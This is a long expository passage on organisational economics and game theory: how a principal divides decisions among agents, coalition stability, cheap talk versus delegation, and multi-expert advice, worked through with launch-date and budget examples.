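| 1 | 10 | 00 | 11 | 01 |
| 2 | 00 | 11 | 10 | 01 |

The principal wants 11. If she gives both policies to agent 1, she gets 10, and if she gives both to agent 2, she gets 00. So she gives A to agent 1 and B to agent 2. Agent 1 wants A to be 1 whatever B is, since he prefers 10 to 00 and 11 to 01. Agent 2 wants B to match A, since he prefers 00 to 01 and 11 to 10. Wherever they start, agent 1 sets A to 1 and agent 2 then matches it by setting B to 1, so 11 is a global equilibrium.

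Now suppose each agent makes one final decision and can predict how the other will reply. If agent 1 moves first, he knows agent 2 will match him, so he is choosing between 00 and 11. He prefers 00, so he sets A to 0. If agent 2 moves first, he knows agent 1 will set A to 1 in any case, so he is choosing between 10 and 11, and he picks 11. The principal can still get what she wants by having agent 2 move first.

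This works only if the decisions are final. If the agents can keep revising them, agent 1 can leave 11 by setting A to 0. That produces 01, his worst outcome, but agent 2 will respond by setting B to 0, and agent 1 ends up with 00, which he prefers to 11. He then leaves A alone, because if he changed it back to 1, agent 2 would change B back too.

This takes little foresight. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) measures foresight by the fixed number of steps that countries look ahead when they join or leave a coalition. Looking ahead one step is the same as not looking ahead at all. Agent 1 needs to look ahead only two steps, to his own change and agent 2's reply.

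De Donder and colleagues examine when foresight changes the outcome of voting on two policies. They compare the outcome in which each policy is the majority's choice given the other with the outcome of voting on them in turn, when voters anticipate the second vote. The two outcomes are the same, whichever policy comes first, if voters can be placed on a single scale where those further along want more of both policies, and if more of one policy makes voters want more of the other. The voter in the middle of the scale then decides both policies, so he has no reason to use the first vote to influence the second.

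A principal who divides a decision among agents with different preferences can't count on this. De Donder and colleagues also give an example in which voters differ both in what they want most and in how they trade one policy off against the other. The example has several Kramer-Shepsle equilibria, and whichever policy they voted on first, voters with foresight would not reach all of them.

### Agents who act together

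In the two-agent example, both agents prefer 00 to 11. If they can make a binding agreement, agent 1 sets A to 0, agent 2 sets B to 0, and the principal loses the outcome 11 even if she calls agent 2 first. A non-binding promise would not be enough when agent 2 is called first. Once agent 2 had set B to 0, agent 1 would do better to break his word and set A to 1, which gives him his favourite outcome, 10. Agent 2 can foresee this, so he sets B to 1.

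The two copies of agent 3 can get from 11 to 00 without a binding agreement, as long as they can talk before they decide. Since 00 is a local equilibrium, neither has a reason to break his promise if he expects the other to keep his.

Game theorists call an equilibrium strong if no group of agents can change their policies together in a way they all prefer. They call it coalition-proof if no group can make such a change that its members would stick to without enforcement. In the two-agent example, 11 is coalition-proof but not strong, and with the two copies of agent 3 it is neither.

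Strength is a strict requirement. If all the agents who hold policies act together, they can produce any vector, so the principal's favourite is strong only if there is no other vector that they all prefer. The structure in the two-agent example has no strong equilibrium, because both agents prefer another vector to 11, its only equilibrium. *Efficiency and Stability in a Process of Teams Formation* (2021) likewise finds that there may be no state that is stable against coalitions. It then considers a standard that allows for foresight, under which a coalition may forgo a profitable move because another coalition's next move could harm one of its members.

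*Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (Bonifacio, Fonseca-Mairena and Neme, 2025) is more encouraging about coalitions that look only at the immediate effect of a move. It gives a condition under which stable outcomes exist and, for a certain class of preferences, people are sure to reach one. But people in its model choose whom to join and aren't assigned policies, so a principal can't simply apply the condition to her agents.

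The principal can sometimes protect herself by choosing different agents. Suppose she replaces agent 1 with someone who ranks the outcomes 10, 11, 00, 01. Like agent 1, he wants A to be 1 whatever B is, but he agrees with her on one more comparison because he prefers 11 to 00. He therefore has no reason to join agent 2 in a deal for 00, or to set A to 0 if he moves first.

In the six-outcome example, she already has this protection. When agent 3 holds A and agent 2 holds B, the only vector agent 2 prefers to 11 is 21, and the only one agent 3 prefers is 00. They cannot agree on an alternative, so 11 is a strong equilibrium. It also remains stable when the agents anticipate each other's moves, whichever of them moves first.

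The principal can talk to the agents to get them to expect, and so choose, the equilibrium she wants. But if the agents talk to each other, they can coordinate on an outcome they all prefer to hers. If there is such an outcome, as with the two copies of agent 3, she should speak to each agent herself and keep them from speaking to each other. If neither the whole group nor any smaller group can gain by acting together, she can let them talk freely, provided they can't trade favours. In the six-outcome example, agent 1 holds no policies when the principal gets 11, but he ranks 11 last and might offer another agent something in return for changing the outcome.

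## How many agents does the principal need, and what must she know about them?

Whether a suitable organizational structure exists depends on which agents are available to the principal. Settepanella and colleagues use simulations to estimate how likely one is to exist. They give each agent a random ranking of all the policy vectors, then check whether any structure makes the principal's favourite vector a local equilibrium. They repeat this many times with 6, 7 or 8 binary (two-valued) policies and 2 to 8 agents.

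If the principal may leave some agents idle, her chance of success rises steeply as agents are added and approaches 100%. An extra agent can't hurt her, because she can leave him idle. If every agent must get at least one policy, her chance peaks at about 40–50% when there are roughly half as many agents as policies, and then falls.

With eight binary policies there are 256 vectors, and under random rankings each structure has a 1 in 256 chance of making the principal's favourite stable, however it divides the policies. Four agents give her 4⁸ = 65,536 structures to choose from, so on average 256 of them work. This average exaggerates her chance of finding one, because it is raised by cases where the agents like her favourite and many structures work at once. If the agents dislike it, she may have none.

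The same reasoning shows why policies with more values are harder to delegate. If each of n policies has m values, the principal can choose among 4ⁿ structures with four agents. Each has a 1 in mⁿ chance of working, so on average (4/m)ⁿ structures work. Her chance of having at least one that works can't be higher than this average, so with eight policies of five values each, it is at most 17%. Success also falls as the number of values rises in the simulations with four agents.

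### A formula for the chance of success

Settepanella and colleagues also derive an approximate formula for binary policies when agents may be idle. For each policy, at least one agent must prefer the principal's favourite to the vector that differs from it only in that policy. A random agent does so with probability 1/2, so all h agents fail to with probability 1/2ʰ. Treating the n policies as independent gives

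(1 − 2⁻ʰ)ⁿ.

For eight policies, this is about 60% with four agents and 97% with eight.

The policies are not really independent, because an agent who ranks the principal's favourite highly will probably prefer it to most changes. For example, he prefers it to both of two given changes with probability 1/3, not 1/4, since any of the three vectors is equally likely to be his favourite among them. This makes it more likely that the principal can find someone for every policy. The exact probability is

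Σ (−1)ᵏ C(n, k) / (k + 1)ʰ, summed over k from 0 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n policies. The term 1/(k + 1)ʰ is the probability that all h agents would change each of k given policies, because each agent would have to rank the principal's favourite last among k + 1 vectors.

However, finding someone for every policy is enough only if the principal can copy her agents. Without copies, this probability is an upper limit on her chance of success. With two policies and two agents, the true chance is 55.6%, the formula gives 56.3% and the upper limit is 61.1%. The formula's two errors nearly cancel here, but they may not in larger cases.

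The following table is for eight binary policies. An agent "agrees" with the principal on a policy if he would keep her preferred value for it when all the other policies are set as she wants.

| Agents | Approximate formula | Every policy has an agent who agrees | Every agent agrees on some policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 31.4% | 79.0% |
| 4 | 59.7% | 70.6% | 62.4% |
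| 6 | 88.2% | 90.3% | 49.3% |
| 8 | 96.9% | 97.2% | 39.0% |

Settepanella and colleagues conclude that diversity among agents plays a key role. The table supports this, but also shows that separating the decisions helps even without diversity. If a single agent controls all eight policies, the principal gets what she wants only if her favourite is also his, which has a probability of 0.4%. If she can give each policy to a separate copy of him, the probability rises to 11.1%. Using agents with different rankings raises it further, to 97.2%.

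### Why it hurts to give everyone something

The last column shows why success falls when the principal has to use too many agents. Some agents would change her favourite whichever policy they held. One in 9 agents is like this, compared with 1 in 256 if an agent's views on the eight policies were independent. She can leave such an agent idle if the rules allow it, but if she has to use him, she fails. With eight agents, the chance that none is like this is 39%, so if she has to use all eight, her chance of success is at most 39%.

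Settepanella and colleagues give a different explanation, which seems to rest on a mistake. For n policies and h agents, they count C(n, h) ways to give every agent at least one policy, out of nʰ structures, and suggest that success follows this ratio. But with two policies and two agents, C(2, 2) is 1, although there are two ways to give each agent one policy. For eight policies and four agents, their ratio is 70 out of 4,096, or less than 2%, far below the 40–50% in their own simulations. The correct count is 40,824 out of 65,536. The error doesn't affect the simulations, which test the structures directly.

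In practice, giving every department head a say can leave a principal worse off. She may need a large pool of agents to choose from, but she doesn't have to use all of them.

### Hiring agents who resemble the principal

Settepanella and colleagues also simulate a principal who can choose agents similar to herself. They measure similarity by the Kendall distance, the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring items that turns one ranking into another. For example, turning the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4 into 3, 1, 2, 4 takes two swaps. To create an agent, they start with the principal's ranking and make a random number of swaps, up to a set limit. Every agent must get at least one policy.

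One simulation has five policies, two with two values, two with three and one with four. When the limit is a quarter of the greatest possible distance, the principal succeeds in about 40% of cases with two agents and 80% with five. In another simulation, with seven binary policies and a limit of half the greatest distance, she succeeds in about 23% of cases with two agents and 75% with seven. If the seven agents' rankings were completely random and she had to use them all, her chance of success would be at most 39%, so even this loose similarity helps a great deal.

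Similarity is still a poor guide to what any particular agent will do. Settepanella and colleagues admit that their measure is largely arbitrary, and it counts disagreements about every pair of vectors, though only a few pairs matter. Suppose there are seven binary policies, and the principal ranks the seven vectors that differ from her favourite in one policy directly below it. An agent who ranks those seven above her favourite, but otherwise agrees with her, is only 7 swaps away from her out of a possible 8,128. Yet he would depart from her favourite whichever policy he controlled.

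Even agents who mostly disagree with the principal can choose the outcome she wants. In *How to get what you want when you do not know what*, a working paper later published in 2012, Marengo and Pasquali give an example with three binary policies, where the principal wants 000 and all three agents most prefer the outcome she likes least. The agents' rankings of the outcomes are 16, 17 and 19 swaps away from hers out of a possible 28, while a random ranking would be 14 away on average. But when each agent decides one policy, 000 is a local equilibrium, and under the agenda in the example they reach it from six of the eight starting points. A principal choosing agents should therefore ask how they would decide the policies she might give them, not how much they agree with her overall.

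### How much the principal needs to know

Settepanella and colleagues find every possible equilibrium with an algorithm that applies their theorem's test to every policy vector. The algorithm needs each agent's complete ranking, and its running time can grow extremely fast with the number of agents and vectors. Settepanella and colleagues say it is practical only when there are very few of either.

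A principal who wants one particular outcome needs much less information. Suppose she plans to give each of ten binary policies to a different agent. For each policy, she needs to ask every agent whether he would choose the value she wants if the other nine were set as she wants. She then has to match each policy to a different agent who said yes for it, which a computer can do quickly even with many policies and agents. This takes ten questions per agent, whereas establishing an agent's complete ranking of the 1,024 possible policy vectors would take about 8,800 comparisons.

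The principal needs to know more about agents who will hold more policies, because they could produce more alternatives to her favourite. Giving each agent fewer policies therefore also reduces what she has to find out.

These questions establish only that her favourite is stable. To know whether the agents will reach it from any starting point, she must also know what they would do in other circumstances. An agent who decides one of ten binary policies may face 512 settings of the other nine. But if the principal knows the status quo and controls the agenda, she can trace the agents' moves one by one and needs to know only the choices they would make along the way.

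Her information also has to be reliable. If she has a 95% chance of being right about each of the ten agents, and her errors are independent, she has about a 60% chance of being right about all of them. A single mistake can affect more than one policy, because other agents may respond to the change it causes.

### Finding out what the agents want

The principal can't always rely on what agents tell her about themselves. In the example with six outcomes, she gets 11 by giving A to agent 3 and B to agent 2. Agent 1 ranks 11 last. If he pretends that he too would keep A at 1, she may give A to him instead. He will then set A to 0, agent 2 will set B to 1, and the result will be 01, agent 1's favourite. So an agent may have a reason to lie about his preferences beforehand, even if he never chooses strategically once he is in charge.

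Watching the agents decide is safer, but each decision reveals only what an agent wants in the circumstances at the time. If the owner of the firm sees the head of sales choose a summer launch for the old design, she doesn't learn when he would launch the new one. She may need the new design in place before she can find out, and to get it she must already have a suitable engineer.

Settepanella and colleagues acknowledge that perfect knowledge of the agents' preferences is unrealistic, but argue that standard models of incentive contracts require just as much knowledge. They suggest that in future models the principal could learn from the agents' behaviour and change the structure as she goes. The structure would then both produce decisions and reveal what the agents want. They also suggest allowing for strategic behaviour and changing preferences, and using incentive contracts to make up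 for an imperfect structure.

### When the principal doesn't know what she should want

Marengo and Pasquali instead study a principal who wants the organization to perform well but whose ranking of the policy vectors may be wrong. Disagreement is then useful, because an agent who departs from her wishes may show her a better policy vector.

They simulate 1,000 random problems with eight binary policies, which they divide equally among one, two, four or eight agents with random rankings. Whenever the organization tries two different vectors, the principal compares their performance and swaps them in her ranking if she had them in the wrong order. Her ranking starts out unrelated to true performance, with a correlation of about 0. When each agent decides only once and nobody receives incentive pay, the correlation after trying every starting point is:

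| Agents | Final correlation with true performance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.79 |

A single agent always chooses his own favourite, so the principal sees one outcome and learns nothing. Eight agents produce about 42 different outcomes, depending on where they start. If she pays the eight agents enough to make them follow her ranking, the correlation falls from 0.79 to 0.45, because they stop trying things she wouldn't have chosen.

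This variety also gives her more control when she does know what she wants. By picking the best starting point, a principal with eight agents gets an outcome that ranks, on average, fewer than five places below her favourite of 256, without paying anyone. With one agent, the outcome ranks about 128 places below her favourite. In the published version, Marengo and Pasquali (2012) conclude that it is generally better to divide decision rights as finely as possible.

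However, these results depend on stopping after each agent has decided once, even though the agents may still want to change the outcome. If the agenda repeats, 78% of the paths with eight agents end in a cycle, compared with 58% with two agents and none with one. The simulated principal doesn't choose which agent gets which policy, so one who picked her structure carefully could expect fewer cycles. Still, given the high rate, she shouldn't assume that a finely divided organization will settle down by itself. The model also doesn't show how she could learn the agents' preferences, since she learns only how well the policies perform.

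### Agents who keep each other in check

Diverse agents may also restrain each other, so the principal would have to observe less. Schram (2019), in *Self-Managing Terror*, develops this idea for militant groups whose leaders can't safely watch their fighters, but suggests it could also apply to police forces, aid workers and company managers.

In his simplest example, two agents repeatedly choose between two tasks, D and F. The leader wants them to do whichever task local circumstances require, which is D 60% of the time and F the rest. Only the agents can see which task is required. One agent always prefers D and the other always prefers F. Each gets 2 points for doing his preferred task, 2 points if his teammate does that task, and 1 point for doing the required task.

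If both do what they prefer, the agent who likes D averages 2.6 points per period and the agent who likes F averages 2.4. If both do what the leader would want, their averages rise to 3.4 and 2.6 respectively, but each is sometimes tempted to break the arrangement. When circumstances require D, the agent who likes F can gain 1 point by doing F. If that ends the cooperation for good, he loses an average of 0.2 points in every later period. He therefore resists only if he is patient enough to value a point in the next period at about 0.83 points now or more.

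Two agents who both prefer D have no reason to restrain each other. They average 4.6 points each if they always do D, but only 3.4 if they follow the principal's wishes. Agents would rather work with others like themselves, so the principal must be able to decide who works with whom.

In the more general version of the model, the best pairs of agents have opposite preferences, about equally far from what the leader expects to want. Replacing one of them with someone who fully shares the leader's goals can make the team perform worse, because the remaining agent has less to fear from a breakdown in cooperation. But if the two opposed agents wouldn't cooperate anyway, the leader is better off with the replacement.

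Schram's result depends on conditions that the model of Settepanella and colleagues excludes. His agents look ahead, observe each other and punish bad behaviour. Doing what they each prefer is also an equilibrium, so they could always go back to it, but Schram mostly assumes that they choose the equilibrium that is best for the leader. His evidence that real organizations work this way consists of case histories of militant groups, which illustrate the theory but don't test it against other explanations. The example does show that foresight among agents can help the principal if they want such different things that doing what she wants is their best compromise.

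## What is lost when one agent knows more than the principal?

In the earlier case, only the engineer knows how long the new design needs for testing, and the engineer always wants to launch four weeks later than the owner does. The right launch date for the owner is equally likely to be any date in the next 80 weeks.

This is the standard case in the economics of advice and delegation. Treat the 80 weeks as a scale from 0 to 1, and let θ be the right action for the principal, which only the agent observes. For an action a, the principal's loss is (a − θ)² and the agent's is (a − θ − b)², where b is the agent's bias. A bias of four weeks out of 80 gives b = 0.05. Because the losses are squared, an eight-week error causes four times the loss of a four-week error.

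If the owner ignores the engineer, her best choice is to launch in week 40. Her expected loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083, the same as if she were off by 23 weeks every time.

### Asking him for advice

The owner can ask the engineer for the right date and then decide herself. But he can't credibly report an exact date, because if she subtracted four weeks from his answer to correct for his bias, he would add eight, then she would subtract eight, and so on.

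He can credibly say something vaguer. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, show that under standard assumptions, the agent in effect reports only which of several intervals θ lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in their proof that such equilibria exist, but corrected it and confirmed the theorem.)

Suppose the engineer can say "early", "middle" or "late", and the owner responds by choosing the midpoint of the interval he names. At the boundary between two intervals, he must be indifferent between the two launch dates, so the date he wants must lie halfway between them. If the intervals have lengths l₁ and l₂, the point halfway between their midpoints is (l₂ − l₁)/4 above the boundary. He wants a date b above the boundary, so

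l₂ − l₁ = 4b.

Each interval must therefore be 16 weeks longer than the one before. Three intervals of about 11, 27 and 43 weeks fit into the 80 weeks. Four would need more than 0 + 16 + 32 + 48 = 96 weeks, so three is the most he can use. The owner launches in about week 5, 24 or 59, depending on what he says. If the right date is week 30, he would like week 34, but he says "middle" because week 24 is closer to week 34 than week 59 is.

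With j intervals, her expected loss is

1/(12j²) + (j² − 1)b²/3,

a formula set out by Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*. For three intervals and b = 0.05, this comes to about 0.016, equivalent to a constant error of ten weeks. It is the best result cheap talk can give her. There is always another equilibrium in which he says nothing useful and she ignores him, although both of them prefer the one with three intervals.

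### Letting him decide

If the owner lets the engineer set the date, he always launches four weeks too late. Her loss is b² = 0.0025, less than a sixth of her loss from asking his advice.

She can do slightly better by setting a latest date. Let the cap be c. The engineer takes the date he wants, θ + b, as long as it is no later than c, and otherwise takes c. Her expected loss is

b²(c − b) + b³/3 + (1 − c)³/3.

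The loss is smallest when c = 1 − b, where it equals b² − (4/3)b³, or about 0.0023 in the example, with a cap at week 76. The cap affects him only when the right date is after week 72, and in those cases the right date is week 76 on average. Week 76 is therefore the date she would choose if she knew only that he wanted a later one.

The dates she allows him are his delegation set. In 1977, Holmström posed the problem of choosing the best set. Melumad and Shibano (1991) showed that the best set is an interval in the standard case, so the owner can't gain by also forbidding dates in the middle. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) considered more general preferences and found that an interval is still best when the agent is sufficiently aligned with the principal.

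No arrangement brings the owner's loss to zero. If one always produced the right date, then when that date was week 40, the engineer could act as if it were week 44 and get a launch in week 44, which he prefers. The same argument rules out a perfect arrangement for any bias other than zero, as long as the owner can neither check what he knows nor make him pay for a later date. A smaller bias still reduces her loss. Halving a small bias cuts the loss from free choice to a quarter, but the loss from cheap talk only to about half.

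### When it is better to delegate than to ask

Delegation can still beat advice when the bias is larger than four weeks, as long as the agent can use at least two intervals. The second term in the cheap-talk formula alone is then at least b², which is the whole loss under free choice. So in the standard case, a principal who can learn anything from cheap talk does better to let the agent decide.

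Cheap talk stops working when b reaches 1/4, or 20 weeks, because the second interval would have to be 80 weeks longer than the first. Letting the engineer choose freely is still better than ignoring him until b reaches about 0.29, or 23 weeks. Beyond that, his knowledge no longer makes up for his bias unless she sets a well-chosen cap, which remains useful until b reaches 1/2.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal prefers delegation to communication as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. The owner therefore has to weigh the engineer's four-week bias against how uncertain she is about the right date. If that date could vary by only ten weeks, b would be 0.4, and she would do better to pick the middle date herself than to give the engineer a free choice.

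Dessein also finds cases in which she does best to put an intermediary in charge. Suppose the engineer's bias is 16 weeks, so she loses 0.04 by letting the engineer choose freely. She could instead let a project manager with a bias of 12 weeks decide on the engineer's advice. Their biases differ by only four weeks, so the loss from poor communication is again about 0.016. The manager's bias adds 0.15² = 0.0225, for a total of about 0.038. The gain is small and depends on finding someone with the right bias.

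Advice isn't always this much worse than delegation. The owner distorts the engineer's advice by trying to correct it, which she can do because she knows how his favourite date relates to hers. But many decisions involve a large number of options whose effects are poorly understood, and then his recommendation may not tell her which option she would prefer. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) studies decisions of this kind and finds an equilibrium in which advice leads to exactly the choice the expert would make if the decision were delegated.

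### Why she must keep her promise not to overrule him

When the engineer is free to choose and picks week 44, the owner can work out that the right date is week 40 and will be tempted to move the launch. If he expects her to move it, he will ask for a later date, and she will again have to interpret cheap talk. Delegation works only if he believes she won't act on what she learns from his choice.

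A neutral mediator barely helps. Suppose the engineer reports to a mediator, who recommends a date to the owner but leaves her free to ignore it. The best mediator reduces her loss only from 0.0159 to 0.0158, according to a formula that Jain and Roy take from Goltsman and colleagues (2009). Most of the improvement from delegation comes from her commitment not to interfere.

If Baker, Gibbons and Murphy are right, she can make that commitment inside a firm only as an informal promise. She may still have reason to keep it if she and the engineer expect to make many similar decisions together. Overruling him once saves her 0.0025. If he never trusts her again and only gives advice, she loses an extra 0.0134 on every later decision. She therefore keeps her word if each decision matters to her at least 16% as much as the one before it. The promise is harder to keep when they disagree more, and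 for a bias of 16 weeks the figure rises to 66%.

She can also protect herself from temptation by ruling out some dates in advance. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, study a principal who can do this but can't promise to accept the agent's choice among the remaining dates. They compare her to a university that commits to either tenuring or dismissing a lecturer, but not to following the department's recommendation.

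Suppose the owner binds herself to launch on one of ten dates, about eight weeks apart. When the right date is between weeks 12 and 20, the engineer asks for the slot in week 20.2. After his request, the owner would like to launch in week 16, but the next earlier slot, in week 11.8, is as far from week 16 as the one he asked for. She gains nothing by overruling him, so he has no reason to exaggerate further. By the formulas of Kolotilin and colleagues, her expected loss is about 0.0031, not much more than under free choice.

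The table gives her expected loss for larger biases too. If she ignores the agent, it is always 0.0833.

| Bias | Best cheap talk | Excluding dates only | Free choice | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (4 weeks) | 0.0159 | 0.0031 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 (8 weeks) | 0.0308 | 0.0113 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 (16 weeks) | 0.0608 | 0.0392 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 (24 weeks) | 0.0833 | 0.0577 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

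Once the bias is above about 0.197, excluding some dates is better than giving the agent a free choice. With a bias of 24 weeks, the owner would allow only two dates, around weeks 27 and 53, so the engineer could no longer push the launch beyond the 80 weeks. Kolotilin and colleagues also find that a short list of dates works better the less the owner minds occasional large errors, because her error varies under the list but is steady and moderate when the engineer chooses freely.

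A principal might instead let the agent decide but keep a veto. Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically makes her worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, argues that this result does not hold in a reasonable model of delegation and veto. So the case for giving up the power to overrule is less settled than the case for using the agent's information.

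### An agent who still has to find out

So far, the engineer has known the testing time without effort. If he has to investigate first, the promise not to overrule him also gives him more reason to do so. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent's reward for research is proportional to 1 − βp with the promise and 1 − p without it, where p is the probability that the principal is informed and β is the share of his private benefit that the agent would still get from the principal's favourite project.

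For example, if p is 0.5 and β is 0.6, giving up the right to overrule the agent raises this factor from 0.5 to 0.7. The principal also has less reason to investigate once she has given up the decision, which encourages him further.

The principal still shouldn't delegate if she is well informed herself. In the earlier example with Aghion and Tirole's model, she expected 74 when she was informed half the time. If she delegated and stayed equally well informed, she could expect at most 60, the value to her of the agent's favourite project, even if he always found out everything. Aghion and Tirole therefore predict that firms will keep control of the activities they know best from experience.

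Authority also affects what the agent tells the principal. Suppose he has early information that would make her investigation easier. If she can overrule him, he gains from her being informed only when β is greater than his own chance of being informed. If β is 0.6 and his chance is 0.8, he keeps the information to himself. An agent she can't overrule always gains from sharing it, because she can use it only to help him when his own search fails.

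Aghion and Tirole also describe a compromise, in which the agent can start a project without approval and the principal can stop it later at a high cost. The principal then steps in only when a great deal is at stake. The agent makes more effort than he would if he needed her approval, but less than if she could never intervene.

### When a better-informed agent makes things worse

An agent who learns more does not always make better decisions for the principal. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) examines a choice between two actions, where an algorithm makes a public prediction and a human agent has further private information. In one example, a social worker investigates too few reports of child maltreatment because investigating is a burden to him.

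Suppose the agency wants an investigation whenever the probability of maltreatment is above 50%, while the social worker investigates only above 70%. The algorithm puts the probability at 80%. To keep things simple, count only how often the decision turns out to be right:

- If the social worker's own information can move the probability only to 75% or 85%, he always investigates, and the decision is right 80% of the time.
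- If it can move the probability to 60% or 90%, he drops the case at 60%, although the agency would investigate. The decision is right only 73% of the time.
- If it can move the probability to 30% or 90%, he drops the case at 30%, and the agency agrees. The decision is right 87% of the time.

A moderate improvement in his information therefore does harm, because he learns enough to change his mind but not enough for the agency to agree with the change. Xu proves that this can happen only if the principal has to delegate. If she can choose case by case whether to delegate, his having better information never hurts her, because she can decide for herself whenever delegation would be worse. She gains by delegating exactly when his information could lead him to either action and she would agree with him in both cases. A rule that a human must always make the final decision prevents her from delegating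 even then.

### How much the principal should reveal

The principal may know, or be able to find out, something that affects the size of the agent's bias. In Jain and Roy's example, a regional manager advises headquarters on how much capacity to build. He knows local conditions, and he wants more capacity than headquarters does, especially when demand is strong. Headquarters can commission a study of demand that both will see. Good news about demand raises his bias and bad news lowers it, so the study can make his bias vary but can't change its average.

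In one worked example, the bias is about 0.025 if demand is weak and 0.26 if it is strong, and averages 0.08. If the study reveals demand fully, the manager can use five intervals when demand is weak but can say nothing useful when it is strong. Headquarters does better with a vaguer study with two possible results, one leaving the manager with four intervals and the other with two. Headquarters' expected loss, which includes errors in forecasting demand, is 0.0273 with no study, 0.0259 with a fully revealing one and 0.0243 with the best vague one.

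The vaguer study helps because the quality of cheap talk drops each time the manager's report loses an interval, and headquarters can avoid the worst drops. The gain is modest, and it disappears if the two sides end up in the equilibrium where headquarters ignores whatever the manager says. If headquarters can instead commit in advance to a cap on the manager's choice, its loss in the same case falls to 0.0067, and it does best to run no study at all.

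## Can several decisions or several agents recover the loss?

A principal who faces one decision and one biased but better-informed agent always loses something. She may lose less, or nothing, when there are more decisions or more agents to ask. An agent who disagrees with her about each decision may still agree about how the decisions should relate to one another.

### Two experts and two decisions

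Suppose the owner of the firm has to set the advertising and testing budgets for a product launch. The right amounts depend on facts that the head of production and the head of sales both know and she doesn't. Whatever the right amounts are, the head of production would spend 10,000 more on each. The head of sales would spend 10,000 more on advertising and 10,000 less on testing.

Neither manager agrees with her about either budget, so if she lets one set advertising and the other set testing, both budgets will be wrong by 10,000. But the head of production agrees with her about the difference between the budgets, because he would add the same amount to both. The head of sales agrees with her about the total, because he would only move money from one to the other. She can therefore ask the head of production for the difference and the head of sales for the total, and work out both budgets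 from their answers. If the right budgets are 60,000 for advertising and 40,000 for testing, the managers report 20,000 and 100,000. Half the sum of these figures gives the advertising budget, and half the gap between them gives the testing budget.

To check that neither manager wants to lie, count in units of 10,000, so that the biases are (1, 1) for the head of production and (1, −1) for the head of sales. Let S be the error in the total and D the error in the difference. With squared losses, as before, the managers lose

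½[(S − 2)² + D²] (head of production) and ½[S² + (D − 2)²] (head of sales).

The head of production's report affects only D, and he does best when D is zero, whatever S is. The head of sales affects only S, and he does best when S is zero. So both tell the truth, even if they expect the other to lie, and the owner loses nothing.

The same reasoning can be shown on a plane, where each point is a pair of budgets and a manager's bias is an arrow from the owner's best point to his own. Her best point is closer to his than any other point on the line that passes through hers at right angles to the arrow, so he can be trusted to choose along that line. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that with more than one expert and more than one dimension, full revelation is possible in almost all cases, however large the conflict of interest, so biases of 100,000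 would make no difference in the example.

In an earlier draft with the same title, Battaglini (1999) shows that with squared losses the arrows don't have to be at right angles, as long as they don't lie on one line. Suppose the head of sales would overspend only on advertising, while the head of production would still overspend on both. The owner can then ask the head of sales for the total and the head of production for the advertising budget, and give testing the rest. The head of sales now affects only testing, where he agrees with her, and the head of production affects only how the total is split. However, each now tells the truth only if he expects the other to.

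The owner doesn't even need reports. In the original example, she could let the head of sales set the total budget and the head of production decide how to split it. In the model of Settepanella and colleagues, the principal divides a fixed list of policies among the agents. The owner has to change the list, because no assignment of the original two budgets would have worked.

Battaglini developed this result partly to explain the committees of the US Congress. One-dimensional models implied that a legislature learns most from committees that share its preferences, yet studies found that many committees had unusually strong views. If issues have several dimensions, the direction of a committee's bias matters more than the strength of that bias. He cites the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act, where supporters of tighter rules talked almost entirely about health and the environment, and opponents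 almost entirely about jobs and the economy.

### Conflicting reports, errors and collusion

Two experts can help with a single decision too, but less reliably. Suppose two engineers both know the right launch date, both want to launch four weeks after it, and the owner always picks the earlier of the dates they report. If one engineer reports the right date, the other gains nothing by lying. The owner would ignore a later date, and an earlier one would move the launch further from the date the engineer wants. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, prove that experts with biases in the same direction can always reveal everything this way.

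Battaglini objects that such equilibria depend on arbitrary beliefs about what conflicting reports mean. If the engineers occasionally make honest mistakes, the earlier date may be the mistaken one, and the owner has no good reason to prefer it. He shows that in one dimension, full revelation is impossible if there is even a tiny probability of error. It remains possible in his two-dimensional case because any difference is compatible with any total, so the owner never has to work out who lied.

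This last argument assumes that budgets can take any value, including negative ones. Ambrus and Takahashi give the example of a policymaker who divides a fixed sum between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. Following Battaglini, the policymaker would let the right-wing analyst's report determine education and the left-wing analyst's report determine the military. But if the right-wing analyst reports 70% for education and the left-wing analyst reports 40% for the military, she can't follow both, and she doesn't know which analyst lied.

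Whichever analyst lied, her response must leave him no better off than the truth would have. Ambrus and Takahashi show that full revelation is possible exactly when she can find such a response to every pair of conflicting reports. She always can if the lengths of the two biases add up to at most half the greatest distance between two possible states. In the owner's case, it is enough that each budget can fall anywhere within a range of 40,000.

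When the range of possible states is limited, large biases can prevent full revelation unless they point in similar directions. Ambrus and Takahashi consider a robustness condition that excludes implausible responses to conflicting reports. Under this condition, if the possible states form a two-dimensional area with a smooth edge, full revelation fails even for tiny biases, unless they point in exactly the same direction. But they also find that, under mild conditions, experts whose biases aren't exactly opposed can convey some information, however large the biases are.

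The owner also loses accuracy if the managers are often slightly wrong. She can trust only one of them on the total and only the other on the difference, so she can't average their estimates. If both were unbiased and made independent errors of the same average size, averaging would halve her expected squared error.

Links between the dimensions matter when there is only one expert. Ambrus and Takahashi cite Levy and Razin (2007), who found settings with several dimensions in which a single expert's advice becomes almost worthless as his bias grows. This can happen with the budgets. Suppose the owner can consult only the head of production and knows that a large difference usually goes with a large total. If he reports a large difference, she will also raise the total, which he wants, so he has a reason to exaggerate. If the head of sales tells her the exact total, she doesn't need to infer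 it from the difference, and he no longer has this reason to exaggerate.

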